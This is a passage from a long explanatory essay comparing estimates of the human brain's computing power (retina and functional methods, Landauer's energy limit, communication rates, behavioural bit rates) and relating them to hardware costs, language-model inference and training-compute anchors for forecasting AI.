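The retina performs many computations that Moravec's calculation leaves out. It can compensate for its own delay by anticipating where a moving object will be, and it can signal that an expected flash has failed to appear. It also adjusts to light levels that vary by a factor of about a billion over a day, and helps suppress vision while the eyes jump from one point to another.

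One way to include all of this is to train an artificial neural network to predict the signals that leave the retina. Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) did so for salamanders watching natural scenes. The correlation between the network's predictions and the cells' responses was above 0.7, close to the limit of about 0.8 set by the cells' variability. The network uses about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to predict a single ganglion cell, but most of that computation is in early layers that many cells can share. Divided among 2,500 cells, it comes to about 10⁷ FLOP/s each. Batty and colleagues (2017) built a different network for primate cells, which Carlsmith estimates uses 10⁸ FLOP/s per cell, assuming the cells share no computation.

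For a retina with a million ganglion cells, these networks imply 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, 10,000 to 100,000 times Moravec's estimate. Scaling these figures up to the whole brain in the same ways as before gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Most of that range lies above the 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ that Carlsmith derived by counting signals.

He treats this as only weak evidence for a higher figure, with good reason. Research on such networks is still at an early stage and has not established how small one could be. The networks also have to reproduce the spikes of particular cells, whereas Moravec's estimate covered only detecting the edges and motion that those spikes signal. The strongest evidence comes from EfficientNet-B2, a program that recognises objects in photographs. It needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to process ten colour images a second, each 224 pixels square. The salamander network needs twice as much to predict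 2,500 cells' responses to a black-and-white patch 50 pixels square. EfficientNet-B2 has to find edges in order to recognise objects, so edge-finding can't explain why the salamander network needs so much computation.

The neuroscientist Barak Pearlmutter expected Moravec's figures for robot vision to be accurate. If they are, closing the gap would require the retina's other functions to take at least 10,000 times as much computation as its edge and motion detection. Carlsmith would find that somewhat surprising. Moravec's 10⁹ is probably too low for everything the retina does, but perhaps not by several orders of magnitude. However, neither network covers the full range of lighting and contrast that a real eye handles, so an adequate one might be larger.

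The retina may also be a poor sample of the brain. It is specialised for one set of tasks, has to be thin and transparent, and has fewer connections than the cortex. Its signals travel mostly in one direction, while cortical areas constantly send signals back to one another. Moravec answered that vision matters so much for survival that evolution probably packed more computation into the retina than into average nerve tissue. Several retina researchers whom Carlsmith consulted were fairly sympathetic to scaling up from it. One of them, Markus Meister, saw nothing especially simple about the retina, which probably has a hundred cell types, counting subtypes.

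The retina probably learns less than the rest of the brain, and this difference is harder to dismiss. A machine modeled on the retina might be fast enough to see but have no computing power set aside for learning new skills. Adding learning, through gradient descent or Benna and Fusi's model of synapses, would multiply Moravec's estimate by somewhere between 2 and 30.

### Starting from vision, speech and translation

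Kurzweil applied the functional method to sound localisation and to the cerebellum. In a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford, Eric Drexler used deep-learning systems whose computing requirements were known. For each system, he guessed what fraction of the brain's current activity a person would need for the same narrow task. Dividing the system's computing requirement by that fraction gives an estimate for the whole brain.

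Drexler took a network that sorts images into 1,000 classes and needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to process ten images a second. The visual cortex makes up more than a tenth of the brain, and he assumed that this kind of recognition would take about 1 percent of the visual cortex, or roughly a thousandth of the brain. The whole brain would then correspond to 10¹³ FLOP/s. He applied the same method to Baidu's speech-recognition system Deep Speech 2 and to Google's translation system.

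| Task | Program's cost, FLOP/s | Guessed share of brain activity | Implied whole brain, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting ten images a second | 10¹⁰ | 1 in 1,000 | 10¹³ |
| Transcribing speech as it is spoken | 10⁹ | 1 in 1,000 | 10¹² |
| Translating a sentence a second | 10¹¹ | 1 in 100 | 10¹³ |

Drexler concluded that a machine with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which cost about $150,000 in 2017, probably equals or exceeds the brain's raw capacity. This conclusion depends on his guesses about what share of the brain's activity each task takes, and he invites readers to substitute their own. For the image program to imply a brain of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, recognising objects would have to take only a ten-millionth of the brain's activity, equivalent to the work of about 9,000 average neurons. That seems far too little for something so important to survival. Vision is a fairer test than chess because natural selection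 favoured brains that were good at it.

The calculation can still be wrong if the program does less than the person. Drexler's translation program handles vocabulary, grammar and idiom, and he excluded broader understanding from the share of the brain he assigned to it. But no one knows whether the brain separates these language skills from broader understanding. If a translator can't choose the right idiom without understanding the situation, the 1 percent is a guess about a process the brain doesn't carry out separately.

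Carlsmith examined this problem in more detail for the visual cortex. Units in the early layers of networks trained to recognise objects respond to lines and edges, as many cells in the visual cortex do. Cadena and colleagues (2019) used such a network to predict the activity of neurons in the primary visual cortex of monkeys, the first cortical area to process what the eyes see. The network accounted for about half of the variation that the pictures could explain. But the pictures could explain more than 15 percent of the variation in only about half of the 307 neurons, and in those the average was about 28 percent. Overall, the network accounts for roughly 7 percent of the variation in the activity of the 307 neurons.

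At least some of the rest isn't noise, because in mice, activity in the same area also reflects how the animal is moving and where it believes it is in a virtual maze. The 7 percent also doesn't necessarily measure shared computation. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording pointed out that a trivial fact about a computer can account for half of the variation in its transistors' activity.

An estimate from the visual cortex therefore needs two corrections, one for the other work that the cortex does and one for any shortfall in the program:

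whole brain = program's FLOP/s × increase needed to match people ÷ (visual cortex's share of the brain × share of its capacity used for the task)

Carlsmith estimates that the visual cortex has very roughly 1 to 10 percent of the brain's neurons. If EfficientNet-B2, which uses 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, already classifies images as well as people do, and this task takes 1 percent of the visual cortex's capacity, then the whole brain's computing power is 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. If the task takes only 0.1 percent and a program as good as a person would need ten times as much computation as EfficientNet-B2, the estimate rises to 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

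The evidence on the shortfall is mixed. Geirhos and colleagues (2018) found that networks beat people by more than 5 percentage points at identifying objects shown for a fifth of a second, though people generally did better on altered images. Barbu and colleagues (2019) found that programs' performance fell by 40 to 45 percent on pictures designed to remove the usual biases of test sets. Newer programs soon recovered much of this loss, so part of the shortfall came from poor training, which is weak evidence of how much computing power the task needs.

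Carlsmith gives the functional method less weight than counting signals, but takes the visual-cortex estimates as weak evidence that his range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ isn't much too low. These estimates are useful because they don't depend on firing rates or the computation per spike, as most of the counting estimates do. Only the estimates from networks that predict retinal signals suggest a clearly higher figure.

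### Whether a social region could be the starting point

Applying the method to social cognition would require a brain region whose social function is known and a program that already performs that function. No region clearly meets both conditions.

Of the abilities that programs imitate, face recognition comes closest to social cognition. Some patches of the visual cortex respond more strongly to faces than to other objects, and programs can match a photograph to a name. But people also read a face for mood, attention and intent, and it is unclear where recognition ends and interpretation begins. Carlsmith had this difficulty even with ordinary object recognition, since he couldn't say where classifying something as a child stops and seeing a child in danger starts. An estimate based on face recognition would also mainly cover vision. Similarly, Deep Speech 2 turns a voice into text, while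 a listener also notices that the speaker is annoyed.

Even the first condition fails for the regions that become active when people think about others' beliefs. Brain scans can show where activity rises during a task, but not what inputs a region receives, what it outputs or what it computes in between. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister* (2019) records his doubt that neuroscientists will have much success assigning a role to each small piece of the brain, such as the anterior cingulate cortex, a region deep between the brain's two halves. The pieces are massively interconnected, and a signal injected into one turns up in many others. He considered the retina an exception because it has a fairly unambiguous function, which is to supply all the brain's visual input.

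One could try Drexler's version, which needs only a program and a guess at the share of the brain involved. The amount of computation a language model uses to answer false-belief questions is known, but most of it concerns grammar, facts and everything else the model can write about, and nobody knows how to separate the part that tracks Sally's belief. The share of the brain that a person uses for the same question is just as uncertain. With guesses for both, the estimate could take almost any value.

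The functional method is also limited in what it can show about abilities that machines still lack. It works only where a program already does the job, so it starts from the parts of the brain that proved easiest to imitate. If those parts were easy because they need little computation, scaling up from them underestimates the computing power of the whole brain. Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ covers social cognition only if the tissue responsible for it does about as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina.

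## Energy limits, communication rates and bits of behaviour

The limit method divides the brain's power consumption by the minimum energy physically required to erase a bit, which gives an upper limit on how many bits the brain can erase per second. It requires neither a theory of what synapses compute nor a program that already does part of the brain's job. Other researchers have tried to estimate the brain's capacity from the number of messages its cells exchange or the amount of information in a person's behaviour. None of these quantities is a number of operations per second, although people often treat them that way.

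### The least energy needed to erase a bit

Some physical limits are too high to be useful in estimating the brain's computing power. Lloyd (2000) calculated that a one-kilogram computer could in principle perform 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, but its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion. Carlsmith uses a much lower limit, which the physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961.

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A computer has to store it in something physical, such as an electric charge. Suppose a stored bit could be either 0 or 1, and the computer resets it to 0 whatever it was. Two possible states have become one. By the second law of thermodynamics, the computer and its surroundings together can't lose disorder in this way, so the surroundings must gain at least as much as the bit lost. The computer therefore has to give off heat, and according to Landauer's principle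 the minimum is:

energy per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.693. The air around a person's head is usually cooler than the brain, but the brain sheds its heat into the blood and skull, so the relevant temperature is about 310 kelvins. If the brain uses 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, the calculation is:

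1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 = 3.0 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit

20 ÷ (3.0 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second

Most estimates of the brain's power use fall between 10 and 20 watts, so 20 is a high figure. Perhaps 40 percent of the energy goes to maintaining cells. Using 10 watts and excluding maintenance would lower the ceiling by about a factor of three.

Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, gives a ceiling of 1.6 × 10²², more than twice the correct figure of 7 × 10²¹. He states Landauer's formula correctly but puts the minimum at body temperature at 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. He shows no working, but he probably used the base-10 logarithm of 2, which is 0.301, instead of the natural logarithm. Multiplying kT by 0.301 gives 1.29 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and dividing 20 watts by that gives his ceiling. The error hardly affects his argument, which concerns powers of ten.

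### From erased bits to operations

If the brain did ordinary computer arithmetic, the limit on how many bits it can erase per second would also limit how many operations it can do. When a computer adds 58 and 23 and keeps only the answer, 81, the two original numbers can't be recovered. An operation that turns two 8-bit numbers into one erases at least 8 bits, so 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second would allow at most about 9 × 10²⁰ such operations per second. Real circuits also erase bits during intermediate steps. Hänninen and colleagues (2011) estimated that the most efficient of the digital multipliers they compared erases 512 bits to multiply two 8-bit numbers, which would lower the limit to about 10¹⁹ operations per second.

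But the brain may not do anything like ordinary arithmetic. Carlsmith explains the problem by extending his comparison with the old bridge. Suppose every brick needs a pound of mortar, and the old bridge contains at most 100,000 pounds of it. If the old bridge is made of brick, 100,000 bricks are enough for a new one. If it is made of steel, the weight of the mortar can't be used to estimate how many bricks a new one needs. In the same way, a limit on the bits the brain erases limits the FLOP/s needed to match it only if one FLOP can do at least as much useful work as the brain does for each bit it erases.

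In theory, a computer can do any amount of computation while erasing almost no information. If it multiplies two numbers and keeps one of them along with the product, it can usually recover the other by division, so no information is lost. Computer scientists call such steps logically reversible, and any computation can be built from them. The computer stores its intermediate results, copies out the answer, and then runs the calculation backwards to clear the storage. The extra time and memory appear to be manageable. Finding the two primes whose product is a given large number requires no erasure in principle, because multiplying the primes gives back the original number, but it can still require an enormous number of FLOP.

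Two physicists whom Carlsmith consulted expected the brain to erase a lot of information. Jess Riedel gave the example of a person who sees a rock coming and must dodge left or right. The brain has to extract that one decision from trillions of photons and discard almost everything else about them. Jared Kaplan expected roughly one erased bit per operation in any computing system, since systems seldom do much with a bit before discarding it. Paul Christiano was less sure, pointing out that brains might have relied on reversible operations from the start if evolution had access to useful ones.

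The brain's energy inefficiency is better evidence that the ceiling holds. A typical spike in the cortex dissipates 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ times kT, enough to erase at least ten billion bits at Landauer's minimum. If the spike reaches 10,000 synapses and each arrival takes 100 FLOP to reproduce, Carlsmith's high figure, the total is a million FLOP. The spike would have to do at least 10,000 times as much computation to break the ceiling of one FLOP per erasable bit. This argument takes its figures from the counting method, so it isn't an independent check on that method.

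Engineers are far from building efficient reversible hardware. An Nvidia V100 uses about a billion times Landauer's minimum for each FLOP. Michael Frank, who works on reversible computing, saw no sign of anything like reversible hardware in biology, though he thought some nearly reversible processes might contribute to the brain's computing.

*Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* gives a very different estimate, putting the power that the brain uses for computing and communication at about 3 watts, only 1.26 times a Landauer limit of 2.37 watts. The limit comes from a model in which each new stretch of a neuron's electrical signal erases the previous one. At body temperature, 2.37 watts corresponds to about 8 × 10²⁰ erased bits per second, which is the model's maximum estimate, not a measurement. Sandberg instead used a simulation by Monteforte and Wolf (2010),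 in which neurons lose about one bit per spike, and estimated 10¹¹ bits per second for the whole brain, lower by a factor of eight billion. The brain looks almost perfectly efficient only if one counts nearly every detail of its electrical activity as information. Measurements of a simpler system also suggest that the brain is less efficient than this. According to *Brain activity and cognition*, Laughlin and colleagues found that blowflies use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per bit of visual information, some 17 million times Landauer's minimum.

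Carlsmith concludes that matching the brain is unlikely to take more computing power than the ceiling, although the method isn't conclusive. If he is right, matching the brain doesn't require a model that includes the cell's metabolism, for which Sandberg and Bostrom estimated 10²⁵ FLOP/s. The ceiling is less decisive about the seven-layer network of Beniaguev and colleagues, because running one for every neuron would take roughly 10²¹ FLOP/s, close to the ceiling for 8-bit arithmetic.

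The ceiling applies to the brain, not to the energy a machine would need. Sandberg wrote his paper partly in reply to the physicist Lawrence Krauss, who argued in 2015 that a computer with the brain's capacity would draw more than 10 terawatts, not far below humanity's total power consumption. Krauss inferred that machines were about 120 years from matching the brain's efficiency. Sandberg divided the 10 terawatts by 25 nanojoules, then the average energy used per computer operation, and got 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second. Krauss's power figure therefore depended on a higher estimate of the brain's computing than most, and on inefficient computers. Sandberg noted that one graphics processor already used 0.04 nanojoules per FLOP. At that rate, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would take 40 kilowatts.

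### Counting messages

A computer can also be slow because it can't move information quickly enough to where it is needed. The Graph 500 benchmark tests this by having a supercomputer start from one point in a huge random network and trace its way outwards along the links between points, called edges. The score is the number of traversed edges per second, or TEPS.

A brain can't take the test, but AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015), from a research group that studies the future of AI, treats neurons as the points and synapses as the edges. Each spike that reaches a synapse then counts as one traversal:

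1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes per second = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS

The best computer on the benchmark's list in November 2014, Sequoia at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, scored 2.3 × 10¹³, just above the bottom of this range. AI Impacts inferred that if communication is the limiting factor for both brains and computers, existing hardware was within a factor of about thirty of the brain.

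The TEPS estimate multiplies the number of synapses by firing rates, as Carlsmith's counting method does, so the two aren't independent, although AI Impacts presented its estimate as relatively independent of those based on computation. The TEPS figure does add a comparison with machines on a task that resembles simulating a brain, in which moving data often takes longer than arithmetic. The comparison is loose, since points in the benchmark's networks have about 32 links each, while neurons have thousands.

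Converting TEPS to FLOP/s is more doubtful still. It requires assuming that a computer able to pass messages as fast as the brain would also have the usual amount of arithmetic capacity. The range becomes about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s with 500 FLOP per traversed edge, for example, or about 2 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁴ with Carlsmith's low figure of one FLOP per spike. Any ratio taken from supercomputers reflects how engineers built them. If a manufacturer doubled a computer's arithmetic units and left its wiring alone, this method would double the estimate for the brain. Richard Murphy of Sandia National Laboratories, explaining the benchmark's purpose, complained that machines had become far better at calculating than at moving data. Carlsmith hadn't vetted the communication estimates and mentions them mainly to encourage further work.

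### Ten bits per second

Studies of human behaviour give a far smaller figure. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) argue that human perception, thought and action all proceed at about 10 bits per second. Markus Meister, a neuroscientist, also defended the retina as a starting point for estimates of the whole brain.

He and Jieyu Zheng measure how much a person's choices narrow down the possible outcomes of a task. Their simplest case is a skilled typist copying a manuscript at 120 words per minute:

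2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

Each keystroke carries only about one bit because English is so predictable. If the dozens of keys on a keyboard were all equally likely, each keystroke would carry five or six. After a "q", for instance, the typist will almost certainly press "u". Typists depend on this predictability, and slow down sharply when they have to copy random letters. Small differences in how hard or how long the typist presses a key don't count, because they leave the text unchanged.

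Finger speed doesn't seem to limit the rate. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. A record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, which gives a rate of 12 bits per second for a task that requires almost no movement. Other rates in the survey include 7 bits per second for expert Tetris, 18 for memorising a deck of cards and 39 for speech.

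The senses take in far more than 10 bits per second. Each of an eye's 6 million cone cells, which detect colour, can transmit about 270 bits per second, for a total of 1.6 × 10⁹ bits per second. The ratio between this input and 10 bits per second is about 100 million, which Zheng and Meister call perhaps the largest unexplained number in brain science.

Critics have mostly objected to what the lower number leaves out. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024; reposted by the blog New Savanna, 2024) that the estimate omitted the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. Including these would give a "vastly higher bit rate", he said, though he found the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight". Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, similarly argues that when a person turns a Rubik's cube, the rate counts the decision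 to turn a particular face but not the work of gripping the cube, coordinating the fingers and correcting for a slip.

The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because Zheng and Meister accept that much of the brain handles enormous flows of information. They call the parts close to the senses and muscles the "outer brain" and apply the slow rate only to an "inner brain" that chooses what to do. They think the inner brain runs no faster than behaviour shows, and predict that a person with a high-capacity brain implant would still communicate at about 10 bits per second. Jiang agrees that choosing and confirming what to say limits communication, but regards the speed of any hidden stream of plans or meanings as an open question. The cube result favours Zheng and Meister, although it doesn't measure perception alone, because the competitor also has to memorise the cube.

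They also consider whether people absorb much more than 10 bits per second without noticing. They cite experiments on kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose brains partly rewired to suit the stripes. Learning that edges lie within a range of 40 degrees instead of 180 amounts to only about two bits. This makes it plausible that some unconscious learning involves little information, but one simple visual regularity is limited evidence about everything a child picks up. If they are right, even a person who learned at 10 bits per second for a century without sleeping would acquire only about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, less than 4 gigabytes.

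### How much computing a few bits can take

Estimates of 10 bits per second for behaviour and 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain's computation can both be correct, because the number of operations needed to produce a bit depends on the task. EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10⁹ FLOP to assign a photograph to one of 1,000 categories. That choice yields about 10 bits, so each bit takes about 100 million FLOP. Adding two 8-bit numbers can yield 8 bits with a single operation.

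A count of the bits exchanged in a conversation leaves out the processing needed to understand and answer what is said. Suppose Maria asks Tom how his job interview went. He pauses and says, "Fine." If eight replies were equally likely, his choice of word would carry three bits. To make sense of it, Maria has to pick out his voice from others in the room, notice the pause, remember how much he wanted the job, and consider whether he is disappointed or merely tired. She then has to decide whether to ask more or change the subject, even though her reply may also be a single word.

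Jiang observes that a short sentence can convey so much because the speakers already share a language, a history and a relationship. The words only update what they have in common, and the bit rate measures the size of that update. It does not include the knowledge Maria uses to interpret Tom's answer, or the computation needed to find the relevant part of that knowledge.

Even the number of bits depends on how the task is defined. A pause between keystrokes is noise when someone is copying a manuscript, but Tom's pause may be the most informative part of his answer. Zheng and Meister put the rate for listening to English at 13 bits per second. They assume a recommended narration speed of 160 words per minute and the same one bit per character, so their figure leaves out tone, timing and facial expression. Including these would raise the rate, though much of what they convey may be predictable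 from the words.

None of this shows that conversation requires a lot of computing. At EfficientNet-B2's 100 million FLOP per bit, 10 bits per second would take only 10⁹ FLOP/s, a millionth of Carlsmith's 10¹⁵. Zheng and Meister find it puzzling that slow, one-at-a-time thinking should occupy so many neurons. They cite a simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons that reproduces many features of how monkeys make perceptual decisions, and calculate that the human prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in planning and decisions, has as many neurons as 5,000 fruit flies. One possible explanation they offer is that the brain needs so many neurons to switch rapidly between brief subtasks, such as listening, thinking and talking, each of which uses different information.

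The small decision circuit is a poor guide to conversation because the experimenters had already defined the choices. Maria has to think of what Tom's pause might mean before she can decide what it did mean, and the possibilities depend on what she believes about him and what he believes about her.

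## What the estimates tell us about AI

The usual argument from the brain to a date for human-level AI has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A computer that performs X operations per second is fast enough to do everything the brain does.
2. Such a computer will cost P dollars in year Y.
3. Once researchers can afford it, they will soon have the software.
4. Human-level AI will therefore arrive close to year Y.

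The methods in the last three sections are relevant only to the first premise. The second premise is a forecast about the computer industry, and the third is a forecast about research, which measurements of neurons cannot settle.

Even if we knew X exactly, human-level AI could arrive long before Y, because a better program might need far fewer operations per second. If Y passed without human-level AI, that wouldn't disprove the first premise, since a fast computer still needs the right program. An estimate of X is more helpful for working out why a machine has failed. If X operations per second are enough, and a machine with that speed and plenty of memory still can't follow a conversation, the fault lies in its software or its training.

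### Moravec's forecast and the price of computing

Moravec estimated that matching the human brain would take 100 million MIPS, and he predicted that a computer that fast would cost about $1,000 at some point before 2030. The largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of that speed, and he expected their successors to pass it within a decade. But such machines cost tens of millions of dollars, and he saw no sense in using one to do the work of one person. He thought humanlike machines would be worth building once they cost less than people.

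He estimated the date by extending the trend in computers' capacity, which had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months by the late 1990s. AI programs typically had about 500 MIPS in 1998, so reaching 100 million MIPS would take just under 18 more doublings. A date of 2030 allows nearly 22 months for each doubling, so the forecast could hold even if growth slowed considerably.

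Prices for Nvidia's AI servers listed in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) suggest that Moravec was about right. In 2023 dollars, each $1,000 spent on a server bought about 5 × 10¹² FLOP/s of peak performance in 2017, 2 × 10¹³ in 2020 and 5 × 10¹³ in 2023. Adjusted for inflation, Moravec's $1,000 was nearly $1,900 in 2023, enough for almost 10¹⁴ FLOP/s seven years before his deadline. Graphics cards for home computers also exceed 10¹⁴ low-precision operations per second, for a few thousand dollars or less.

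The chips reach these speeds in specialised arithmetic, multiplying large grids of 16-bit numbers, whereas a MIPS rating describes how fast a computer runs ordinary programs. Moravec's forecast for memory has been much less accurate. He expected memory and speed to keep growing together at one megabyte per MIPS. Nvidia's H100, the processor in the 2023 server, performs up to 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second but has 80 gigabytes of memory, while his rule would give it 25,000 times as much.

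In May 2023, the lowest cloud price for renting an H100 GPU was $4.76 an hour, according to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who think a program might optimistically get 10¹⁵ useful FLOP/s out of it. The table applies that price and speed to several estimates of how much computing power the brain's tasks require.

| Estimate | FLOP/s | H100s needed | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10¹⁴ | a tenth of one | $0.48 |
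| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10¹⁵ | 1 | $4.76 |
| Carlsmith, top of preferred range | 10¹⁷ | 100 | $476 |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, low | 10²⁰ | 100,000 | $476,000 |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, high | 10²¹ | 1 million | $4.8 million |

If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, the processor already cost less per hour in 2023 than a worker on the US federal minimum wage of $7.25, but if it takes 10²¹, no employer could afford it. The argument's second premise is therefore no more reliable than its first. Because researchers disagree about how complicated a neuron is, the estimated price varies by a factor of a million.

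### Whether hardware sets the pace

Moravec gave a historical reason to expect software to follow hardware. Computers became a hundred thousand times as powerful between 1960 and 1990, yet a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS in 1990. Funding had tightened and the number of research groups had grown, so researchers bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. He blamed the lack of computing power for the field's slow progress. After 1990, the power available to each program doubled every year, and programs began to read print, transcribe speech and steer vehicles. Chess programmers had access to some of the largest computers all along, and their programs went from playing very badly to beating the world champion.

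The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, asked whose computer was supposed to determine the pace of AI progress. If it was the typical researcher's, he argued, firing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest would speed up progress. Moravec answered that giving everyone's equipment to 1 percent of the laboratories would have put those laboratories about seven years ahead, but the political fallout would probably have cut funding by 90 percent. Hanson replied that a tenth of the budget, spent on a hundredth of the researchers, would still leave each of them better off.

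Moravec then built a model of the trade-off. It starts with 1,000 researchers, each with a 100-MIPS computer that costs $100,000 a year. It assumes that human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS and that the price of computing halves every year. A millionfold increase takes 20 doublings, so the researchers get the speed they need in year 20. If half of them leave and the others take over their computing budget, they get it in year 19. With 125 researchers it is year 17, and with ten it is year 14. Moravec doubted that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries in that time, because many discoveries depend on luck, and more people have more chances to be lucky.

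In this model, losing 99 percent of the researchers makes the hardware available only six years earlier. But Hanson pointed out that the model leaves out how the number of researchers and the speed of their computers affect the rate of discovery. Without that, the model can't be used to determine which plan is best. He added that if a larger workforce created no extra difficulties, the best plan would be to stop research immediately and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

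Hanson's other objection was stronger. Moravec saw progress keeping up with hardware in chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition, but Hanson pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they expected a shortage of computing power to hold them back. They had chosen problems where they thought programs lacked knowledge, which faster hardware doesn't obviously supply. Moravec replied that human intuition needs terabytes of accumulated knowledge as well as great speed, which concedes much of the point. When Hanson pressed him, he maintained only that computing power was the pacing factor "under current circumstances".

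Machine learning has since blurred the distinction between the two shortages. Carlsmith describes training as a way to turn computation, data and other resources into software that nobody would otherwise know how to make. A program trained on a huge collection of text can learn much of the knowledge that researchers once expected to encode by hand, and it can usually learn more when trained with more computation. So hardware did turn out to matter for the fields Hanson had in mind.

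Moravec was less successful at predicting how people would use the hardware. He told commentators that designs more specialised than neural networks seemed much better for robots, because robots have fast serial processors and the brain doesn't. One of them, Dan Clemmensen, suggested adding reprogrammable chips to an ordinary computer, and guessed that less than $6,000 worth of them could match Deep Blue. Moravec agreed that specialised hardware, such as graphics hardware, sometimes helped, but thought the advantage might be fleeting. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, and most run on processors descended from graphics hardware.

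### Running a language model

One can compare the brain estimates with programs that people use every day. A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each token it uses its parameters, the numbers that training has adjusted, in one multiplication and one addition each. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* therefore uses the rule of two FLOP per parameter per token. Meta's Llama 3 405B has 405 billion parameters, so writing 50 tokens a second takes:

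2 × 405 billion ≈ 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token

8 × 10¹¹ × 50 ≈ 4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s

This is about a twenty-fifth of 10¹⁵. Many models need less because they use only some of their parameters for each token. One that used 50 billion would need 10¹¹ FLOP per token. At 50 tokens per second, which is more than ten times as fast as most people talk, it would need 5 × 10¹² FLOP/s, or 1/200 of 10¹⁵.

*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* states that Llama 3 405B needs 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP for 100 tokens, but the paper's own rule gives 8 × 10¹³. This tenfold overestimate makes the model seem to need almost as much computation as a human brain.

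The comparison suggests that many tasks people find hard, such as answering examination questions or writing code, take much less computing power than the brain is thought to have. Developers can use some of the difference to get better answers by having the model write out thousands of tokens of working first. The comparison is not evidence that 10¹⁵ is too high for the whole brain, because a person also sees, moves and keeps learning, and the calculation for the model covers only writing.

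A model that makes silly mistakes at 5 × 10¹² FLOP/s may still have too few parameters for the task. A model with more parameters needs more operations per token, so size and speed are linked. The brain has 250 to 2,500 times as many synapses as Llama 3 405B has parameters. If a synapse stores about as much as a parameter, the brain's advantage in storage is larger than its estimated advantage in speed.

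### Training and the lifetime anchor

People acquire most of their abilities while growing up. Multiplying the brain's estimated operations per second by the length of an upbringing therefore gives a guess at how much computation it would take to train a machine to the same level. This guess is called the lifetime anchor. With 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and 30 years, it is:

10¹⁵ × 30 × (3.15 × 10⁷ seconds per year) ≈ 10²⁴ FLOP

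Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, released in 2023, and that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, released in 2025. How these totals compare with the computation a human brain does during an upbringing depends on the estimate of the brain's computing power.

| Brain, FLOP/s | 30-year upbringing, FLOP | GPT-4's training, in upbringings | Grok 4's training, in upbringings |
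|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 2,000 | 50,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 20 | 500 |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 0.2 | 5 |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | 0.00002 | 0.0005 |

Neither model matched people at everything. So if the brain's figure is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, training past the lifetime anchor with today's methods is not enough to produce a machine with an adult's abilities. The models' failures are much weaker evidence that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is too little to run such a machine, because a poorly trained program can fail on a computer that would be fast enough for a better one.

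The models may learn less efficiently than people in some respects, or from the wrong material. A child tries things and sees what happens, including how other people react, while a language model gets most of its training from text that others have written. If the brain needs 10²¹ FLOP/s, the models may instead have had far too little training. That seems less likely, because they would then have learned a surprising amount from a fifty-thousandth or a two-thousandth of the computation a brain does while growing up.

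It is unclear whether a person or a large language model has had more to learn from. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that about a million nerve fibres bring the brain 10⁸ bits a second, or about 5 × 10¹⁶ bits over 30 years of waking life. That is 10,000 times as much as the text used to train GPT-3. But at Zheng and Meister's rate, a person could take in only 3 × 10¹⁰ bits in a century of learning, less than a hundredth of GPT-3's text. The estimates differ because the first includes everything that reaches the brain, much of it repetitive, while the second includes only what gets through to thought and action.

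A child also starts with a brain that evolution has shaped. If much of what makes human learning efficient is already present at birth, a calculation that starts at birth leaves out most of the computation behind that learning.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Open Philanthropy asked Ajeya Cotra, a senior researcher there, to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. The blogger Scott Alexander introduces her 2020 report in *Biological Anchors*. Where Moravec had asked when a brain's worth of hardware would be cheap, she asked when someone could afford to train the software. In her model, that happens once:

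training budget × FLOP per dollar ≥ FLOP needed with 2020 methods ÷ improvement in methods since 2020

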